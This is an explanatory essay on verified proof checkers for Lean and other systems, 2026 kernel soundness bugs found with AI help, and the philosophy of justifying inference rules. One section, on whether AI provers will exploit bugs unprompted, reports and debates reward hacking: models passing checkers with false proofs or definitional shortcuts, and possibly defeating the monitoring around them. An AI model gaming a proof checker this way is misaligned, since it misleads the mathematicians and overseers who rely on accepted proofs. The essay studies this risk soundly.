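Harrison proved his results inside HOL Light. Because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, Harrison always made the system doing the proving stronger than the system under study. Full HOL Light can prove the consistency of a version without the axiom of infinity, the axiom that there are infinitely many objects. To prove the full version consistent, Harrison added a new axiom that provides a larger universe of sets. His proofs covered a model of the OCaml kernel rather than the program itself, and the model left out the part that handles new definitions.

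Candle covers both. It runs on CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has its own machine-checked correctness proof, so Candle's theorem applies to the machine code that runs. Milawa's theorem also applies to machine code, because Milawa runs on a Lisp system that Myreen and Davis had verified earlier. Unusually, Milawa can also replace its own checker. It starts with a kernel that checks proofs in small, slow steps, and switches to a faster checker when a user proves that the faster one accepts only theorems the slow one could also have proved.

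Both proofs still depend on HOL4, a relative of HOL Light with its own kernel. HOL4 is small and has many users, which is a good reason to trust it but does not prove it sound.

MetaCoq proves that the checker follows Rocq's typing rules, but does not try to prove the logic consistent. The proof takes as an axiom that every computation in Rocq's logic eventually stops. This property, called strong normalisation, implies consistency, so Rocq cannot prove it. The MetaCoq paper describes this approach as replacing a trusted code base with a trusted theory base, so users have to trust a few pages of theory instead of a large program. The proof left out some parts of Rocq, including its module system.

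### Lean's logic as set theory

*The Type Theory of Lean* (Mario Carneiro, 2019) gives the main argument for the consistency of Lean's logic, by translating Lean into set theory. Lean arranges its types in levels called universes. The type of whole numbers belongs to the universe `Type 0`, which is an object in `Type 1`, and so on, because a universe that contained itself would lead to a paradox. To translate a universe, Carneiro needs a set so large that forming new types from its members never produces one outside it.

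*Inaccessible cardinals* provide such sets. They are infinite sizes, larger than the size of the set of whole numbers, that cannot be reached by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. If an inaccessible cardinal exists, the sets built up before that point satisfy all the axioms of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists, because it would then prove its own consistency.

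Bresolin and Mamino explain in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that the translation turns each Lean proposition into either the empty set or a set with a single element, and each proof of a proposition into an element of the corresponding set. `False` becomes the empty set, which has no elements, so no proof of `False` can exist.

Each Lean proof uses only finitely many universes. The argument therefore assumes, for each whole number *n*, the consistency of ZFC plus the claim that there are at least *n* inaccessible cardinals. In practice, a few inaccessible cardinals are enough. In a Zulip Chat Archive thread from February 2024, Jason Rute recalled that Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, uses no more than about four universe levels.

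A consistent system can still prove false statements. Bresolin and Mamino give the example of ZFC with the added axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". If ZFC is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem it cannot refute this axiom, so the enlarged system is also consistent, even though the axiom is false. This leaves open whether Lean, even if consistent, could prove false statements about whole numbers.

If Lean is consistent, then for some statements, a proof in Lean guarantees that the statement is true. One example is Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If it were false, some even number would be a counterexample, and a finite calculation would confirm it. Lean can do that calculation, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved the conjecture. The Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to a statement of the same form.

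The twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, has a more complicated form. No single calculation could show it to be false, because one would have to rule out every pair beyond some point. Bresolin and Mamino's theorem covers this case. It shows that Lean and ZFC with the inaccessible cardinals prove exactly the same sentences of second-order arithmetic, the language for statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A mathematician who trusts this set theory can therefore accept a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture. Most of the sets and functions in everyday mathematics can also be described in this language, though statements about all functions on the real numbers at once cannot be expressed in it.

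Bresolin and Mamino describe the set theory as ZFC plus "there are infinitely many" inaccessible cardinals, but their proof uses only finitely many at a time. If a single axiom provided infinitely many, the set theory would prove that Lean is consistent, which is a statement about whole numbers. Lean cannot prove that statement if it is consistent, so the two systems would no longer agree.

They formalised in Lean the proof that Lean can derive whatever the set theory proves in this language. A Lean user needs the opposite direction, that the set theory proves whatever Lean does, and Carneiro's proof of that exists only on paper. In principle, one could use it to translate Lean proofs automatically into Isabelle's version of set theory, where a program unrelated to Lean could check them, but someone would first have to formalise it there.

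### Lean4Lean

Carneiro's 2019 argument was about the logic of Lean 3. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) states that users never reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel. Lean 4 was an almost complete rewrite. Its developers kept the kernel but extended it, mostly for speed, and introduced some soundness bugs. The redesign also made the old external checkers unusable.

Two of the changes affected the logic itself. One lets the kernel treat a pair as identical to the pair formed from its two components. The other is direct support for *nested inductive types*, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. Carneiro says these changes significantly affect the theory and his earlier proof no longer applies directly, although work by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of them. Breitner thinks people exaggerated the worries about nested types. The kernel can replace such a definition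 with two ordinary ones that refer to each other, one for trees and one for lists of trees. He always found the theory behind this plausible and thought the risk lay in the complicated bookkeeping that the replacement needs.

Both may be right, since a theory can be plausible even when its proof is missing. Bresolin and Mamino's theorem builds on the 2019 account and has the same gap.

Carneiro responded by writing Lean4Lean, a new checker for Lean 4, in Lean. It can check all of Mathlib and takes 20 to 50 per cent longer than the official kernel. Its main advantage is that people can state and prove theorems about it in Lean. Carneiro argues that tests are a poor defence against soundness bugs because such bugs occur in situations the developer never thought of, and that independent checkers and formal proofs are needed too.

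The plan for the proof has two parts. Carneiro defines Lean's typing rules mathematically, as a relation

Γ ⊢ e ≡ e′ : α,

which means that, given the assumptions in Γ, *e* and *e′* are equal expressions of type α. Then he proves that functions in the checker respect this relation. He had done this for some representative functions by 2026, and the work led him to one soundness bug in the official kernel. He had not yet worked out in full which equations an inductive definition may add to the logic, and he calls this the largest remaining piece of the theory.

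Formalising the theory also exposed a mistake in Carneiro's 2019 proof of *unique typing*, the property that if an expression has two types, those types are equal. The proof sorted derivations into numbered layers. It works only if substituting an expression from layer *j* into one from layer *i* gives a result in the higher of those two layers, but in general the result is only in layer *i* + *j*. With layers 3 and 2, this is layer 5 instead of the required layer 3. Carneiro (2024) reported the error in an earlier version of the paper and turned the theorem back into a conjecture. The consistency argument still holds because it can be made without unique typing, but proving the checker correct requires some version of that property.

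The rest has taken years. According to *Lean4Lean: Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (POPL 2026), nobody had yet formalised the proof that Lean's logic is sound in set theory as of January 2026. In October de Moura expected the verification of Lean4Lean to be finished within a few months. By early December Breitner had heard rumours that an AI system had finished the theory, but nothing had been published.

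### A verifying checker

AI systems became good at finding bugs in 2026 and soon found some in the Lean kernel and other checkers. Breitner did not want to wait for Lean4Lean, so he first tried what he calls a *verifying* checker, which does not need a theorem about Lean's logic as a whole. It justifies each step, so every accepted proof has its own justification, even though nobody has proved anything about the checker in general. A *verified* checker, by contrast, comes with one proof that covers everything it will ever accept.

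On 30 July he asked Claude to modify nanoda, a Lean checker written in Rust, by adding a small LCF-style system for set theory. Each Lean expression *e* would stand for a set, written [*e*]. Whenever the checker simplified *e* to *e′*, it also had to prove that [*e*] = [*e′*]. Whenever it decided that *e* had type *t*, it had to prove that [*e*] was an element of [*t*]. For example, simplifying "the function that adds 1, applied to 2" to "2 + 1" would require a proof that both expressions stand for the same set.

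After a few weeks the prototype could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow. It had to build and store many statements about sets and repeat work that an ordinary checker can skip. For example, suppose the checker has established that [*f a*], the result of applying *f* to *a*, is an element of some set. It does not follow from set theory alone that [*f*] is a function or that [*a*] is a possible input. Lean's typing rules would normally guarantee both, but the prototype could not rely on them, so it had to work out the types of *f* and *a* again. Breitner calls this extra work a "certification tax".

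He abandoned the prototype and published its code only as an archive. A useful by-product was a separate tool that rebuilds any of Lean's inductive types from five basic ones and proves that the rebuilt version obeys the expected rules. For instance, once the tool has built trees from simpler types, the logic no longer needs to treat their definition specially.

### Con-leche and con-ron

The finished checker, con-leche, is a different program, written in Lean and accompanied by a general theorem about it. De Moura calls it the first Lean kernel that is itself written in Lean and proven consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof, under supervision by Breitner that de Moura describes as heavy. Lean has included con-leche since version 4.35.0, and people used it in November to check the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

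The theorem is about *environments*. An environment is the full list of axioms, definitions and theorems in a development. As de Moura states it,

every environment that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory.

A model assigns a set to everything in the environment, much as Carneiro's translation does. It assigns the empty set to `False`, so an environment containing a proof of `False` has no model, and con-leche never accepts such an environment.

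Taken literally, the theorem also means that con-leche must reject an environment in which a user declares, as an axiom, that `False` has a proof, because that environment has no model. The official kernel is right to accept it. An environment with a false axiom that is consistent with everything else, such as a wrong figure for the strength of a steel beam, could still have a model.

The proof assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because the proof is written in Lean and con-leche accepts Lean's ordinary mathematics. Without one, the proof would establish Lean's consistency within Lean itself, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The proof removes the risk of programming mistakes in the checker without slowing it down. De Moura reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about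 30 per cent fewer instructions than the official kernel.

The official kernel checked con-leche's proof. AI agents had found bugs in that kernel over the summer, but a bug would matter here only if the proof made use of it. An AI system wrote the proof and might have exploited a bug instead of finding a real argument, though Breitner says he has not seen an AI agent try this in Lean without instructions to do so. Readers do not have to rely on his observation, because they can also run the proof through nanoda, which has a separate code base.

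Like PBLean, con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime software, such as the library for very large whole numbers. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's checking algorithm.

If both programs accept a proof, a compiler bug can have caused a wrong verdict only if the Rust and Lean compilers went wrong in the same way. De Moura considers this very unlikely, and that seems right. But comparing the programs does not protect against errors they share. Both use the same algorithm and rely on the same theorem about it, so an error in the theorem's definitions would affect both.

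Candle's proof addresses the compiler more directly because it extends to the machine code. The Lean developers also want to verify parts of their compiler. For now, con-leche's guarantee doesn't extend as far as Candle's, but it applies to Lean, the proof assistant in which AI systems write most of their large proofs.

### What could still go wrong

If con-leche and con-ron both accepted a proof of `False`, one possible explanation would be that the set theory was inconsistent. No proof can exclude this without assuming something equally open to doubt. Mathematicians have worked with inaccessible cardinals since about 1930 without finding a contradiction, which is good but empirical evidence of consistency.

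A hardware fault could also make a checker accept an invalid proof. Even Candle's theorem is about a mathematical model of a processor, and a real chip can have a design flaw or a memory bit that flips. A theorem about software can't rule out such faults, but repeating the check on a different type of machine makes it very unlikely that both runs go wrong in the same way.

The definitions might also be wrong, as with any soundness theorem. If con-leche's definition of "model" had accidentally allowed `False` to stand for a non-empty set, the theorem would not have ruled out a proof of `False`. Lean4Lean similarly depends on Carneiro's definition of the typing rules. He has to describe Lean as it is, including features that make the proofs harder, because a theorem about a simpler logic would not apply to the program people use.

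The definitions must also be updated as the software changes, or the theorem will describe an old version, as happened with the proof for Lean 3. The Lean developers are simplifying the kernel's logic. One of them, Arthur Adjedj, proposes the changes, and Breitner makes the same changes to con-leche and repairs its proof. Adjedj is also working on simpler kernels, partly so that people can more easily confirm that a kernel's specification is the right one.

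## How have proof checkers failed?

Until con-leche, everyone who checked a Lean proof relied on programs that nobody had proved correct, and users of most other proof assistants still do. Such programs sometimes contain soundness bugs. Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical ones, and Carneiro attributes these bugs to complicated interactions between the kernel's many features. Lean's designers chose simpler foundations and promoted external checkers partly to avoid such bugs, and for years people found very few in Lean.

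In 2026 people began using AI systems to look for soundness bugs. In March, Stérin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 search Rocq, Lean and several independent Lean checkers. They caution that experts helped more with some searches than with others, so the number of bugs found in each system does not show which is the most reliable. In July, a problem with Lean drew public attention.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

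The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture in almost a century.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, the word Lean users write in place of a missing proof. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker, both accepted it.

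Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. The developers had a fix within an hour and released a corrected version of Lean the same day. Their account is *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), which skybrian excerpted at length on the forum Tildes.

The error was a missing check in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types, the feature whose bookkeeping Breitner considered risky. In some definitions, the kernel dropped part of the input without checking its type. The theory of nested types was not at fault. Lean's ordinary input system also checks that part and would have rejected these definitions, so the bug only affected definitions that a program passed directly to the kernel.

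Nanoda did make the check that Lean missed, but it accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug. It failed to verify a name in another kind of expression. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report about Lean. The disproof combined the two bugs by using an expression that Lean never inspected and that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted.

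Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available. Lean4Lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had copied that part of the kernel's design.

According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* (2026), Kumar knowingly used the bug to write the disproof as a joke for the launch of his company, whose product uses Candle, the verified checker he helped to write. Everyone who reviewed the file, including Claude, could tell that the disproof was a cheat.

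The developers concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the disproof needed a separate bug in each program, but that users need current versions of both. Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026 contain the same advice for anyone who has to allow for malicious proofs, and a promise of more investment in testing and independent checkers. The conclusion is reasonable, but anyone who had run both programs a few days earlier would have seen them accept the same false result.

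### Other kernel bugs in July and August

The Collatz bug was one of several. The table lists six that the developers fixed within a month.

| Fixed in 2026 | Kind of error | Who or what was exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | A missing check for undefined variables in one kind of definition | Only users who ran untrusted code alongside the kernel |
| 28 July | Unchecked arguments in nested inductive types (the Collatz bug) | Users who relied on the official kernel alone |
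| 10 August | Failure to recognise that some types might be propositions | Users who relied on the official kernel alone |
| 21 August | Stored answers about equality that depended on the order of questions | Official kernel; nanoda caught it |
| 21 August | A faulty test of whether something is a proposition | Official kernel and nanoda |
| 21 August | A counter overflow that could corrupt memory | Official kernel; nanoda was unaffected |

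Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the last three, using the company's internal models.

The equality bug shows how hard such errors are to foresee. The kernel's equality test is sound but incomplete, so it sometimes returns "no" for equal expressions, though a "yes" is always right. It might therefore confirm that *a* equals *b* and that *b* equals *c*, yet fail to confirm that *a* equals *c*. To save time, the kernel stored its positive results and combined them, so after confirming the first two equations it would also confirm the third. That result was correct, but the kernel now returned different results for the same test at different times. A carefully built input could use this difference to make the kernel generate a rule that did not match the rule's own type.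 An OpenAI agent produced two false proofs this way. The developers replaced the store with one that keeps each result separately.

The faulty test for propositions matters more for anyone who relies on several checkers. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so the kernel must stop people from extracting data from a proof. Otherwise, two "equal" proofs could yield different numbers. The test that guards against this classified some malformed expressions as non-propositions when it should have rejected them. According to Lean's release notes of 21 August 2026, nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too, although the developers believe Lean4Lean did not have the bug. They had to fix the test twice because another file contained a copy of the old version.

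### Failures outside the kernel

A correct kernel can still be part of a system that reports a false theorem. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a tiny Lean "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic's formalisation needed 13 million lines to prove. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the company's staff came across the problem while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

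Lean has a function that extracts part of a string. For certain extreme inputs, its logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. A user could prove from the definition that the result was empty, then run the compiled version and have Lean record as an axiom that it was not. These two claims contradict each other, so any statement can be proved from them.

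The kernel correctly derived a consequence from a false axiom. Anyone who asked Lean to list the theorem's axioms would have seen a fourth beside the three standard ones, with a name that marks it as the result of a compiled computation. PBLean relies on axioms of the same kind, so this case is a working example of the compiler risk that Szeider acknowledged. The Lean team merged a fix for the function's memory problem about three hours after the report and corrected the mismatch itself five days after the report.

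The kernel also depends on lower-level software. Some versions of GMP, a widely used library for very large whole numbers, had bugs that could make Lean produce wrong results in rare cases, so Lean now requires a newer version. Lean's kernel also does not compute numbers larger than 128 megabytes unless a user raises the limit. Memory corruption is a similar risk for Rocq. In *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, a discussion on the Rocq forum, one participant explains that faulty tactics are harmless unless they corrupt memory, but that a user can corrupt Rocq's memory, and he is not sure how to prevent it.

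### Honest mistakes and searches

None of this casts doubt on the theorems in Mathlib. According to Lean's release notes of 14 September 2026, the three bugs OpenAI reported all need a deliberately constructed input, which ordinary source code does not contain. The bugs matter to someone who receives a proof from an untrusted source.

A mathematician who makes a mistake has no particular reason to make it where the kernel has a bug. She might divide by zero or forget a case, and the kernel has caught such errors millions of times. Suppose that it wrongly accepts one invalid proof in a million. If she submits one invalid proof, the chance that it gets through is one in a million. A program that submits a million different invalid proofs, each with the same independent chance, has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted, because

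1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63.

The program then reports the one that passed. A prover that learns from the kernel's responses could need far fewer attempts.

The difficulty of the theorem matters as well. Let *g* be the chance that an attempt produces a genuine proof and *b* the chance that it produces a false one that the kernel accepts. Among accepted proofs, the share of false ones is

b / (g + b).

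Suppose *b* is one in a billion. If the prover solves a textbook exercise half the time, about one accepted proof in 500 million is false. If a problem is so hard that only one attempt in a billion yields a genuine proof, half of the accepted proofs are false, even with the same checker. These numbers are invented, but the formula shows why a checker reliable enough for a library of known results may not be reliable enough for an AI system working on a famous open problem, especially one whose statement might be false. If the statement is false, *g* is zero and every accepted proof exploits a bug.

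### Will AI provers exploit bugs unprompted?

Developers often train AI models by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a test. If the test is a proof checker, an invalid proof that passes earns the same reward as a valid one. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* presents a $256 bet on where this will lead. The bettors are Max, who works in cybersecurity and formal methods, and Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean code for the Mathlib Initiative.

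Max bets that within a year someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof with a flaw that takes experts at least 48 hours to detect. The proof must pass Comparator, the tool for Lean's strictest validation procedure, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must have spent time on it. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. Max argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat. He also thinks it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the bugs it reported by looking for them, or found some because a model had exploited them during training. Such a model worries him because one that had learned to defeat both the kernel and the systems monitoring it could probably deceive people too.

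Thomas also expects more soundness bugs and expects AI systems to try to cheat. He bets that the community would quickly catch any resulting false proof. Tricks that fool a kernel tend to be fragile, and Lean lets people examine a suspicious proof in many ways. For example, they can print each definition as ordinary source code and feed it back into Lean. The faulty definition in the Collatz file fails this test with an error before it reaches the kernel. Thomas concedes that a small trick inside 100 million lines of generated code would be much harder to spot, and that his analysis barely covers misleading statements.

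Breitner wrote in December 2026 that the worry was still theoretical. He had not seen an AI agent try this in Lean without being asked, and the apparent cases he knew of were publicity stunts that made it look as if an agent had been sneaky. He works on the kernel and followed the summer's bugs closely, so he would probably have heard of a public case. But he would not necessarily know what happens in training runs inside AI companies, where Max thinks the problem would start.

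AI systems have also taken shortcuts that did not require a bug in the checker. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that in one swarm of AI research agents in 2026, Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition rather than a real proof, although the checker worked correctly each time. While such shortcuts remain available, a prover under pressure to get a proof accepted has easier options than searching for an error in the kernel. The absence of kernel exploits so far is therefore only weak evidence about what provers would do if people removed the shortcuts.

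### How much does a second checker add?

Suppose that two checkers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a particular false proof. If their failures are independent, the chance that both accept it is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's failures have a cause that affects both, such as a misunderstanding of the same rule. The chance that both fail is then

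0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001,

or about 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times worse than with independent failures, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. If the same cause affects every checker, adding a third or a thirty-sixth barely lowers the figure. Removing the shared cause helps much more.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. The versions were individually very reliable, and six never failed. But more than one version failed on 1,255 of the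 tests, roughly ten times as many as independent failures would have produced, because different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. On two tests, eight versions failed together.

The experiment used student programs for a geometric task, so its numbers do not carry over to proof checkers. It is still relevant to them because it shows that two people can write separate code and make the same mistake, since some parts of a problem are harder than others. The Hindustan Times expresses the usual view of Lean's kernels, that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. The first bug in the table above depends on running untrusted code next to the kernel. Of the other five, nanoda caught or avoided four and shared one. Five bugs are too few to estimate a rate, but the shared one rules out treating the failures as independent. The Collatz bug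 also appeared in Lean4Lean, for the even simpler reason that one checker had taken its design from the other.

The calculation also assumes that nobody is choosing the proof to exploit bugs. For someone who is, the difficulty depends on how many separate bugs they have to find. The Collatz disproof needed two, while the August bug in the test for propositions got past both programs by itself. Adding a checker that uses a different language, different underlying software and a different method for the difficult parts makes the search harder. Another translation of the official kernel would mainly protect against compiler and memory faults.

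### Exported proofs and rival kernels

Much of the risk in the first half of the summer came from running untrusted code in the same process as the kernel. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean reads it, and these programs can change what the word `theorem` does or write to the user's disk. Lean's strictest validation procedure gives the checker only a plain list of definitions, statements and proofs, so the checker runs none of the author's code.

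Lean's release notes of 10 August 2026 list twelve changes to the kernel and related parts of the system. Five fixed definite soundness bugs, only two of which could affect someone who used Comparator. If that person also ran nanoda, those two bugs could affect them only if nanoda had an error too. Several other changes made the kernel check its own intermediate results, so that a mistake in one part is less likely to go unnoticed in another.

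The Lean Kernel Arena, the collection of independent checkers, also helps find bugs. If one kernel accepts a file and another rejects it, at least one of them has an error or limitation to investigate. Lean's June 2026 presentation made this case for the Arena about seven weeks before the Collatz disproof, noting that disagreement exposes bugs that neither kernel would catch alone. Anyone can write and submit a kernel, which De Moura also values for its effect on people's trust. In an interview for Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* (2026), he said that community members had checked OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof with checkers they had built themselves, and that the proof passed.

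Lawrence Paulson, who co-created Isabelle, thinks kernels like Lean's are too large because they have to do too much. He made this criticism in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a few days after the Collatz disproof, and acknowledged that people had found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and might find another the next day. Lean's kernel has built-in support for inductive types and for functions defined by recursion. HOL Light's much smaller kernel has neither. Instead, code outside the kernel constructs such types and functions from simpler ones and proves that they behave as expected. A mistake in that code can make a construction fail, but it cannot produce a false theorem. If Lean worked this way, the bookkeeping error behind the Collatz disproof would have inconvenienced some user without being a soundness bug.

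The larger kernel also has the advantage of evaluating functions directly, which makes calculation-heavy proofs practical. Lean also keeps complete proofs, which other programs can recheck. Paulson observes that the systems that keep complete proofs are also the ones that seem to need everything in the kernel, but he doubts that they do. Breitner's tool for rebuilding inductive types gives his doubt some support, because it does for Lean much of what HOL Light's outer code does, and it caught both false proofs from the equality bug.

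De Moura's case for many kernels and Paulson's case for small ones address different weaknesses. A small kernel has fewer places for a bug, but its users still depend on a single program if nobody rechecks the proof elsewhere. Having many large kernels allows proofs to be rechecked, but each kernel's author has to implement the same complicated rules, which are where separate authors are most likely to make the same mistake. Adjedj's proposed changes to Lean's logic, which the developers call the Kernel Logic Renovation, help with both problems. Simpler rules make a kernel easier to write and leave fewer hard parts that separate authors could all get wrong. Verified checkers such as con-leche go further by excluding whole classes of programming error, including errors that nobody has thought to look for.

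## Is it circular to justify rules of inference by using them?

Every soundness proof, including the one behind a verified checker, is a series of inferences. Even reading the four-row truth table for modus ponens requires a step of modus ponens. If someone needs a reason to trust the rule, it is unclear how an argument that relies on it could provide one.

### Carroll's regress

The difficulty goes back to Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a three-page dialogue in the journal *Mind* from 1895. Achilles has caught up with the Tortoise, who asks him to write down a piece of reasoning from Euclid:

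- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet that Z must be true if they are, and it challenges Achilles to force it to accept Z by logic. Achilles asks it to grant the missing link:

- C: If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise grants C as soon as Achilles has written it down, and still doesn't accept Z. Achilles protests that anyone who accepts A, B and C must accept Z. The Tortoise replies that this is one more claim, which someone might fail to see:

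- D: If A, B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise grants D as well but still doesn't accept the conclusion. Achilles warns that "Logic would take you by the throat, and force you to do it", so the Tortoise has him write that down too, as E. When the narrator returns some months later, they have reached step 1,001, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

The Tortoise needs a step from the premises to Z, but each addition gives it only another premise. Writing a rule down as a premise creates a need for another rule that applies to the longer list. Likewise, a formal system that had the axiom "if P, and if P then Q, then Q" for all P and Q, but no rules, could prove only its axioms. Anyone who reasons must therefore use some rules without first arguing for them.

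Boghossian (2001), in *Knowledge of Logic*, draws a related distinction between being disposed to reason by modus ponens and believing that modus ponens preserves truth. The Tortoise believes C but doesn't draw the inference, while a child may draw it without ever having thought about rules. Carroll's dialogue is now a classic, but Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in an introduction that shares the dialogue's title, record that nobody replied to it in his lifetime.

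### Rule-circular arguments

The regress doesn't prevent people from arguing for a rule after they have begun to use it. The usual argument for modus ponens is:

1. Suppose that "P" and "if P then Q" are both true.
2. By the truth table, if "P" and "if P then Q" are both true, then "Q" is true.
3. Therefore, "Q" is true.

Line 3 follows from the two lines before it by modus ponens. Boghossian calls an argument *rule-circular* when it uses the rule it supports. The inductive proof that a whole logic is sound is usually rule-circular too, because its case for each rule tends to use that rule.

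An argument that lists its own conclusion among its premises is more obviously worthless, because one can "prove" anything that way. The three lines above use modus ponens once to conclude that it preserves truth in every case, but they don't include its soundness as a premise. The argument could also have failed, if the truth table had not supplied line 2.

Other ways of justifying modus ponens have trouble avoiding circularity. Some philosophers have appealed to a faculty of rational intuition, but Boghossian objects that nobody has explained what it is or how it works. Others say that we cannot conceive of a counterexample, but he thinks this is itself a short piece of reasoning. W. V. Quine proposed treating logic like a scientific theory and choosing whichever combination of logic and theory best fits experience. But comparing the combinations requires inferences such as "the best theory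 is the one that predicts O; this theory predicts O; so this theory is best".

If rule-circular arguments never give warrant, it seems that nothing warrants basic logic. Boghossian finds this conclusion unstable because it would undermine its own support. If nobody could have any reason to think modus ponens sound, nobody would be entitled to use it, but the sceptical conclusion itself depends on deductive reasoning.

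### Haack's bad rule

Haack (1976), in *The Justification of Deduction*, argued that deduction is no easier to justify than induction, which goes from observed cases to unobserved ones. "Induction has usually worked, so it usually works" is itself an inductive argument. Haack thinks the truth-table argument for modus ponens is no better, because a parallel argument supports a rule that everyone rejects. She calls this rule *modus morons*. It is affirming the consequent, which infers "P" from "Q" and "if P then Q". Varzi, reviewing her book *Deviant Logic, Fuzzy Logic*, sets out the argument in four lines:

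1. Suppose that "Q" and "if P then Q" are both true.
2. Then, if "Q" is true, "if P then Q" is true.
3. By the truth table, if "P" is true, then if "Q" is true, "if P then Q" is true.
4. Therefore, "P" is true.

Lines 2 and 3 are correct. If we call the whole claim in line 2 "X", then line 3 has the form "if 'P' is true, then X". Modus morons permits inferring line 4, that "P" is true, from these two lines. P and Q could be any statements, so the argument seems to show that modus morons always leads from truths to a truth. Someone who reasons by modus morons can check every line and find nothing wrong.

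Line 4 of the argument for modus morons doesn't follow by ordinary logic, but the argument for modus ponens also needs a step that relies on the rule it is meant to justify. Haack argues that we cannot dismiss the first argument by saying that modus morons is invalid, since both arguments were attempts to establish which rules are valid. She was not defending modus morons, and wrote in *The Grounds of Logic* more than forty years later that she had never thought it a good rule.

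Her argument shows that self-support is not enough, but it doesn't show that the two rules are equally justified, because modus morons supports far too much. "If it rains, it rains" and "if the Moon is made of cheese, then if it rains, it rains" are both true in every row of their truth tables. From these two statements, modus morons permits inferring that the Moon is made of cheese. The same method yields any statement, including both "modus morons is sound" and "modus morons is unsound". Its soundness proof therefore provides no more support than an inconsistent system's proof of its own consistency, the case mentioned earlier in connection with Gödel's second theorem.

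This is a good reason for people who already reason in ordinary ways to reject modus morons. It might not persuade someone committed to the rule, who would still have to infer from the result about the Moon that something had gone wrong. *Deviant Rules*, by Bloch, Pleitz and colleagues, also answers Haack's challenge, using natural deduction, a style of formal logic in which words such as "if" and "and" each have their own rules.

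### Persuading and explaining

Michael Dummett thought that circularity matters only when an argument aims to persuade someone who doubts the rule. In a 1991 passage that Boghossian quotes, Dummett considers a philosopher who already accepts a logical law and wants to know why it is true. An explanation for that philosopher can use the law, just as an explanation of why the sky is blue can start from the fact that it is blue.

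This reply excludes modus morons, because an explanation needs something true to explain and modus morons does not preserve truth. But according to Varzi, Haack responded in 1982 that people still need a persuasive argument for what they already believe, since otherwise any universally accepted belief would count as justified. A community that used modus morons could offer its four lines as an explanation, and supporters of rival logics could do the same for theirs.

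Dummett identifies a legitimate use for rule-circular proofs, but telling a real explanation from a sham one requires already knowing whether the rule is sound. He therefore still has to explain why people are entitled to rely on modus ponens. Schechter and Enoch (2006), in *Meaning and Justification*, consider the suggestion that justifications must end somewhere and that a basic rule is a plausible place to end. They agree that nobody needs an endless series of non-circular justifications, but they find the suggestion unsatisfactory because a person could also decide to stop at modus morons.

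### Boghossian and tonk

Boghossian argues that using modus ponens is part of understanding the word "if". Someone who accepted "P" and "if P then Q" but saw no reason to accept "Q" would apparently not mean by "if" what other people mean. So nobody could first understand "if" and then wait for a proof before using the rule. Boghossian concludes that people may use such a rule without an argument for it, and that a rule-circular argument can therefore give them warrant for believing that the rule preserves truth.

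Modus morons fails this test because understanding "if" doesn't require a willingness to affirm the consequent. Suppose that in some community it did. Its members would infer "P" from "Q" and "if P then Q", just as we infer "P" from "Q" and "if Q then P". We would naturally interpret their "if P then Q" as meaning our "if Q then P", and the rule would then be sound.

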